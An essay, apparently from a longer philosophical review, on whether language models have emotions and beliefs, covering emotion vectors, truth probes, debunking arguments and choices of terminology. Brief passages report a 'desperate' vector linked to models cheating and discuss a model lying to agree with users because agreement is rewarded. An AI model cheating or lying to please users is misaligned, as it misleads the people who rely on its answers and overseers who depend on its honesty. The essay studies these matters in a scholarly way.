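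That is a convincing argument that the vectors matter, but not that they are emotions. In a summary of the study, also called *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. This comparison doesn't settle whether the vectors are emotions. Anderson and Adolphs also mention actors, and distinguish imitating the signs of an emotion from recreating the state itself. They add that a robot without a central emotion state would have no emotions, however well it imitated them. The vectors are internal and affect behaviour, but it is unclear whether that is enough to make them emotions, because they switch from one character to another within a single text.

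It is also unclear what each vector measures. The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to write "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate". It may represent the pressure to reach a goal before time runs out, which could encourage cheating without any emotion. Steering with a vector for urgency, made from stories about people who are busy but content, would help to distinguish urgency from desperation. Steering alone shows only that a vector influences the output. To establish causal abstraction, researchers would also have to show that the network follows a stated set of rules.

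The word "functional" has two meanings here, which adds to the confusion. Anthropic's summary calls the representations functional "in that they influence the model's behavior". A functionalist would also require a state to have the same causes and effects as the human emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) examines what it would take for Claude's functional emotions to serve the same functions as ours. The evidence that the representations influence behaviour is strong, but the evidence that they share the role of human emotions is incomplete, mainly because of questions about persistence and the lack of tests for natural carry-over. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) also notes that Sofroniew and colleagues call the same vectors "emotion vectors", "emotion concepts" and "functional emotions". Only the last term could suggest to a casual reader that the model has emotions. Biologists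 who write "fear-like", modelled on "episodic-like", run a similar risk, though the suffix at least signals doubt.

Anthropic accepts that human terms can lead people to trust a model too much or become attached to it, but argues that avoiding them would make important behaviour harder to notice. Psychology was a useful source of experiments here, since people expect desperation to encourage cheating and calm to prevent it. But the term "emotion concept" would have led to the same experiments, and it describes the evidence more accurately. The choice of term hardly matters to an engineer who uses the "desperate" vector as a warning that a model may be about to cheat, because the warning only has to be reliable. The choice is much more important to anyone who wants to know whether the model can suffer, a question the study does not address.

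## Belief and knowledge in language models

A belief need not feel like anything. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it while asleep. Belief is therefore more likely than emotion to be a state that people and language models share, and philosophers have argued at length about whether the word applies to models.

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when one user asks "What is the capital of Australia?", but answers "Yes" when another writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" Today's leading models would seldom make this mistake about such a well-known fact, but a change of wording can still change a model's answer. Does the model in this example believe that Canberra is the capital? On most accounts, knowing something requires believing it, so whether the model knows the capital depends partly on whether it has this belief.

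### Three accounts of belief

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, compare this with interpretationism, which says that a system has beliefs if we can interpret its behaviour as rational given those beliefs. According to the interpretationist Daniel Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Neither view requires a particular internal structure.

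Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, offer two replies to the objection that models are too unstable to have beliefs. The first is that the two answers about Australia can fit a single belief if the model has aims other than telling the truth. A model that believed Canberra was the capital, but wanted above all to agree with its users, would give both answers, and the second, Sydney, would be a lie. The other reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so one agent believes that the capital is Canberra and another that it is Sydney.

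Both replies have problems. If we can choose the model's desires freely, we can make almost any answers fit almost any belief, so the belief and desire together must also predict something new. For example, a model that wants to agree should accept Melbourne as Australia's capital as readily as Sydney. If it accepts only Sydney, it has more likely learned a common mistake. The idea of separate agents is harder to test, and beliefs that last for only one conversation don't help us predict the next.

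Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for belief is stronger for "language agents", programs that use a model to observe, remember and plan. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town of such agents, each with a written file of its observations and goals. One agent, whose goals included planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. This behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning the goal. If an agent's file contained the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the program read the file before acting, its answers might be more consistent than those of the model alone, and the belief would belong to the whole program.

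Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think the right behaviour is not enough for belief. They require an internal state that represents Canberra as the capital and has the right causal role, for example by combining with desires to produce action. To apply this view, researchers would have to compare the model's activations in the two conversations. If both contained a record of Canberra as the capital, the model might have the belief while something else overrode it in the second answer. If one recorded Canberra and the other Sydney, there would be no single belief to attribute.

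Psychofunctionalists also define belief by its causal role, but they leave it to empirical research on human minds to discover that role. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes an account by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum in which people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence contradicts them, and hold them more strongly over time if undisturbed. By this standard, a model that named Canberra as Australia's capital however the question was worded would still lack the belief if contrary evidence caused it nothing like discomfort. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to meet such criteria.

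It is unclear how many of these human features belong in the definition. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call this the specificity problem in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), because every human belief might have some feature that is not part of what makes it a belief. Shevlin makes a similar point about vision. Vertebrates detect light with one type of cell, and insects and molluscs with another. A definition of vision should include the vertebrate type if it is meant to explain vertebrate vision, but not if it is meant to explain vision in animals generally. Psychofunctionalism may likewise give the right account of human belief without showing that nothing else can have beliefs. This is close to Boyle's view that natural kinds depend on which science we are doing.

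### Representations of the world

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do have internal representations, whether or not these amount to beliefs. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state should:

- carry information about the world
- affect what the system does
- take part in something like ordinary reasoning
- belong to a set of states whose relations mirror relations in the world
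- result from a process of selection, for which they think training qualifies

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game played on an 8-by-8 grid. Nobody gave the model the rules or a description of the board. Even so, researchers could use probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce.

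Othello has fixed rules and only 64 squares, so it is much easier to represent than the real world. Later studies suggested that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, which sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the activations of Llama-2 models contain information about where real cities and landmarks are. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions by combining facts that it stores separately.

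Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, and they describe how to test for this. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the activations encoded the subject as plural, and changing them to encode "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. Researchers could run the same test on a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. They would check whether the activations encode Sydney as the capital, and whether replacing Sydney with Canberra changes the answer to "No".

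### Probes for truth

A model can represent a claim without believing it, as when it represents what a character in a story believes or a statement it is about to deny. Many researchers have therefore looked for an internal sign that a model treats a statement as true. They give a model statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", train a probe to classify them as true or false from the model's activations, and test the probe on new statements.

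Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that such a state must meet to count as a belief. The state should be accurate where we would expect the system to be right, cohere with related states, work the same way across topics, and guide the model's output. Early probes failed the third condition. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements did worse than chance on their negations. Millière and Buckner suggest that these probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence like those on Wikipedia.

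Bürger and colleagues later found a pattern that could explain why the probes did worse than chance instead of merely guessing. They concluded that models represent truth along two directions in activation space. The first distinguishes true from false statements of every kind. The second also does so, but it reverses when a statement contains a negation. Suppose that a true statement without a negation moves the activations 1 unit along the first direction and 2 units along the second. A probe trained only on such statements would learn to use both directions, in proportion to their size:

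score = 1 × (first direction) + 2 × (second direction)

The probe classifies a statement as true if the score is positive.

| Statement | First direction | Second direction | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | 1 | 2 | 5 | True |
| Sydney is the capital | −1 | −2 | −5 | False |
| Sydney is not the capital | 1 | −2 | −3 | False |
| Canberra is not the capital | −1 | 2 | 3 | True |

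The probe gets both negated statements wrong. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements could learn to use only the first direction and get all four right. Bürger and colleagues found that this direction also separates true from false for new statements and unfamiliar topics. Marks and Tegmark had already found that sufficiently large models represent truth in a way that carries over between sets of statements, and that editing the activations can make a model treat a false statement as true.

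The evidence for a general representation of truth is therefore much better than the first failures suggested. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, still see no consensus that models have beliefs. A probe trained on true and false statements might instead detect what experts widely believe, or what is common knowledge, because these usually coincide with what is true. Popular mistakes can help distinguish these possibilities. If many texts wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia, a probe for what people commonly write might classify that claim as true, while a probe for truth should not.

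Newer methods do not depend on labelled statements in the same way. In 2026, Adam Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers could ask an oracle which city a model represents as the capital. They would still need to check that the model uses this information and that the oracle is not answering from its own training.

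It is also hard to measure how strongly a model believes something. Millière and Buckner describe objections by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street to all three common methods. If researchers ask a model how confident it is, chance affects the answer, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If they ask the same question many times and count the answers, the result depends on the settings that control this randomness. If they look at token probabilities instead, these also reflect how the model might word its answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of only 0.6 as the next token because it might begin with "The capital is" instead, so the 0.6 does not measure its confidence that Canberra is the capital.

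### Belief, acceptance and action

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes cannot distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence, for example, may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. The model that answered "Yes" may similarly have accepted Sydney for the sake of the conversation. Accepted claims can guide behaviour, concern any subject and fit together fairly well, so they can pass many tests for belief. They differ from beliefs when circumstances change, because acceptance depends on the practical stakes, while belief should depend on the evidence.

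Researchers could therefore raise the stakes by asking the model to book a non-refundable flight to the Australian capital. Separately, they could change the evidence by giving it a page from an atlas. Friedman and Duede recommend studying behaviour across many such situations, varying a model's training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

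They base this proposal on a 2017 argument by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues that research on brain circuits needs careful studies of behaviour. In research on weakly electric fish, for example, scientists first used electrical signals that covered the whole fish. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produce much narrower signals. When they used narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

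Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many practical questions about models while leaving aside whether models have mental states. Their criticism is a good reason not to infer belief from one probe and one set of statements, but behaviour alone is also ambiguous. If a model agrees that Sydney is Australia's capital and then books a flight to Canberra, it may have represented Canberra as the capital all along, or retrieved the fact only when booking. Probing its activations during the first answer would help to distinguish these possibilities. Packard and McGaugh's injections resolved a similar ambiguity about what rats knew. Friedman and Duede also favour combining internal methods with behavioural tests rather than replacing probes, so their disagreement with Goldstein and Levinstein is largely about where to start.

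Goldstein and Levinstein accept that there is less evidence for stable dispositions to act than for representations. Some of the evidence for dispositions comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT offered more after it had played the role of the player who receives offers. Coding agents provide richer evidence because they break a goal into parts, write code, test it and change their plans when the tests fail. A natural explanation of this behaviour appeals to the agent's beliefs about the code.

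However, Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for doubt. The first is that an agent gets its goals from the user, but this reason is weak, because an employee can also pursue goals that someone else has set. The second is that an agent usually starts each session without memories of earlier ones, though some systems now keep memories for each user. The third is more serious. An agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of competing influences in its training and instructions, and these influences could make a model answer "Canberra" in one context and accept Sydney in another without any belief or desire that explains both.

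Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong evidence, which a model with fixed weights might seem unable to do. Goldstein and Levinstein reply by pointing to in-context learning. A model that reads a credible report that Australia has moved its capital may name the new capital for the rest of the conversation, but it will answer "Canberra" again in the next one. They therefore suggest that a model might have revisable beliefs in its activations, alongside fixed representations in its weights that do not count as beliefs.

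### Debunking arguments

Critics often cite errors like the one about Sydney as evidence that a model has no beliefs and only matches patterns. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But an error counts against a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the error is compatible with having the capacity. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, because they receive tokens and not individual letters.

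Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about Noah. Early and smaller models often gave the same answer. The mention of Sydney might likewise trigger a familiar association before the model retrieves the right fact. If so, the error should disappear when the model has to name the capital before it answers. If the error persists whatever the prompt, the critics' explanation becomes more plausible.

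Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a different argument, that we need not mention beliefs because a model only predicts the next token. This argument leaves out the later training that rewards models for more than predicting text. It also assumes that the objective that shaped a system fully describes what the system does. By the same reasoning, animals would do nothing but reproduce, because evolution favoured those that reproduced.

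Shevlin makes a similar point using Marr's levels. Describing a person's brain cells doesn't rule out that the person has beliefs, so describing a model's calculations doesn't rule out that the model has them either. Grzankowski and colleagues add that a debunking explanation must compete with the explanation it is supposed to replace, and be better. "It predicted the next token" is true of both "Canberra" and "Yes", so it can't explain why the answers differed. We also can't use it to predict which other wordings will cause a mistake. An explanation in terms of beliefs or one in terms of associations might let us do that, so the belief explanation has to make better predictions than the association explanation.

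The argument is stronger against what models write about their own experiences. Human texts often describe feelings, so a model trained on them would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Shevlin also points out that models make up facts about themselves. A version of Claude that Anthropic had running a vending machine business wrote that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". A model writing "I believe" is therefore weak evidence that it believes anything.

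Others argue that a model is only playing a role. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people could use words like "belief" for models much as they do for fictional characters. Shanahan's team did not firmly deny that models have mental states, but Shevlin considers a stronger view that they have none. On this view, the second user met a character who agrees with people, and there is no more reason to ask what the model believes than to ask where Hamlet was on a day the play does not mention.

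Shevlin has two objections. The first is that many companion apps use emotional language and other features that make it hard for people to keep thinking of the character as fictional. The second is that an actor's real beliefs and intentions explain why the character they play behaves consistently. If a model has none, it is unclear what explains its character's consistency. One answer is that the model stitches together patterns from human writing, much as players of a Surrealist game wrote a story by each adding words after seeing only part of it. Shevlin thinks this fits early models better than current assistants, which keep a stable personality, take in new information and work with other agents.

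This second objection shows that role-play needs an explanation, but it does not show that the explanation must involve an actor with beliefs. But a model that can play both a geography teacher and a confused tourist must have some record of the capital that it uses differently in each role. That record could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions even if no character's statements were sincere. The role-play view is therefore a good reason not to take a model's statements at face value, but a weaker reason to deny that it has beliefs.

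### Concepts that depend on how a system works

Shevlin thinks the debunking arguments are right about some mental states. He distinguishes "deep" concepts, which depend on how a system works, from "shallow" ones, which depend mainly on what it does. Mental imagery is a deep concept. Some people who report having no mental images can still judge whether two rotated objects match, though they are slower and more accurate than others. We say that they do the task without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery. Nausea and pain are also deep concepts, so a system as different from us as a language model probably has neither. Shevlin suggests that belief and desire are shallower, which makes them easier to apply to machines.

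Shevlin admits that this is partly a fact about language. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. We say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing from the difference. Shevlin replies that everyday words still matter to people who want to know whether an AI companion understands them.

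For belief, however, Shevlin's distinction largely restates the disagreement between the three accounts. Dennett treats belief as shallow, while Fodor and the psychofunctionalists treat it as deep. The distinction is more useful for comparing mental states. It gives a reason to apply "belief" more readily than "desperation" to the same model, even if both words help to predict what it does.

### Which words to use

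One policy is to describe language models with ordinary words such as "belief" and "knowledge". Grzankowski and colleagues defend this for undemanding states, including belief and knowledge, unless there is specific evidence against them, and recommend more caution about consciousness. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that if a model literally answers questions, it must also have the beliefs and intentions that answering requires. We can't use this argument to work out which beliefs the model has, because it applies to any answer, whether "Canberra" or "Yes". A better argument for the policy is that ordinary words let us predict behaviour in new situations. If we know that a model believes Canberra is Australia's capital, we can predict roughly what it will do when it plans a trip, writes a quiz or corrects an essay.

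The main risk of attributing beliefs to language models is that people will expect too much of them. They may assume that a model will give the same answer however a question is worded, remember a correction the next day and care about being wrong. Some may also infer that it is conscious. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third of whom had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. Another worry is that, by the same standard, a chess computer would have beliefs. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, whereas a language model can combine information about almost any subject.

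A second policy is to use qualified terms. David Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for what a system has when we can interpret its behaviour as if it believed something, whether or not it does. He has also proposed looking inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", which leave out features specific to human belief and desire. With these terms, as with "episodic-like memory", researchers can study a state before settling whether it is the same as ours.

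The disadvantage is that "quasi-" does not specify how the state differs from ordinary belief. The model's belief about Canberra might depend on the wording, last for only one conversation, have no emotional effects or fail to influence its other answers. The prefix covers all of these differences, although the first matters most to someone writing a quiz and the second to someone correcting a mistake. It also suggests a sharper boundary between belief and quasi-belief than there is. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but often do not work out what else would follow. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that such delusions are partly like beliefs and partly like imagination. Shevlin, drawing on Egan, would describe states by several properties that come in degrees, such as how they respond to evidence and how widely they affect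 other conclusions. Researchers who use "quasi-belief" could also report these properties.

A third policy is to define new categories. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a taxonomy of knowledge that extends from worms to language models. In 2024, Ilker Yildirim and Paul distinguished "instrumental knowledge", the ability to do certain tasks, from the "worldly knowledge" that people ordinarily have. They asked how far language models acquire worldly knowledge by building structured models of the world. Under this distinction, the model in the example has instrumental knowledge of how to answer a direct question about Australia's capital. To show that it has worldly knowledge, researchers would have to find that its answers depend on a representation of Australia that also supports other conclusions, such as where the country's parliament meets.

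New categories can describe a system's abilities without implying that it has everything that accompanies those abilities in people. They also avoid treating human knowledge as the standard for every other kind. But researchers who adopt them must validate tests from scratch, and readers will understand the new terms largely through the old ones. A category such as instrumental knowledge may also be too broad. If every ability counts, a worm that avoids a harmful smell and a model that answers questions about Australia both have it, and we still need finer categories to predict what either will do.

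The fourth policy is to avoid mental terms. Shevlin and Marta Halina recommended a mild version in 2019, urging researchers to be careful with rich psychological terms that different fields use in different ways. They did not call for a ban, and Shevlin now takes seriously the idea that models have minimal beliefs. Stronger critics regard any talk of a model's beliefs as a category error. Their best argument is that researchers mislead nobody if they report exactly what a model did, for example that it answered "Canberra" in 94 of 100 wordings of a question and accepted Sydney in the other six.

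But we cannot use such a report to predict how the model will answer a 101st wording, or to explain why it failed in those six. Suppose the user who mentioned Sydney complains that the model lied. A lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, so the complaint is justified only if the model had something like a belief that Canberra was the capital when it answered "Yes". Developers could correct a mistake by supplying better information, but to correct a lie they would have to stop rewarding agreement. They could describe the lie without mental terms as "the model records one city as the capital and outputs another in order to get a higher rating". That description is accurate, but it still assigns the record a functional role very like that of a belief.
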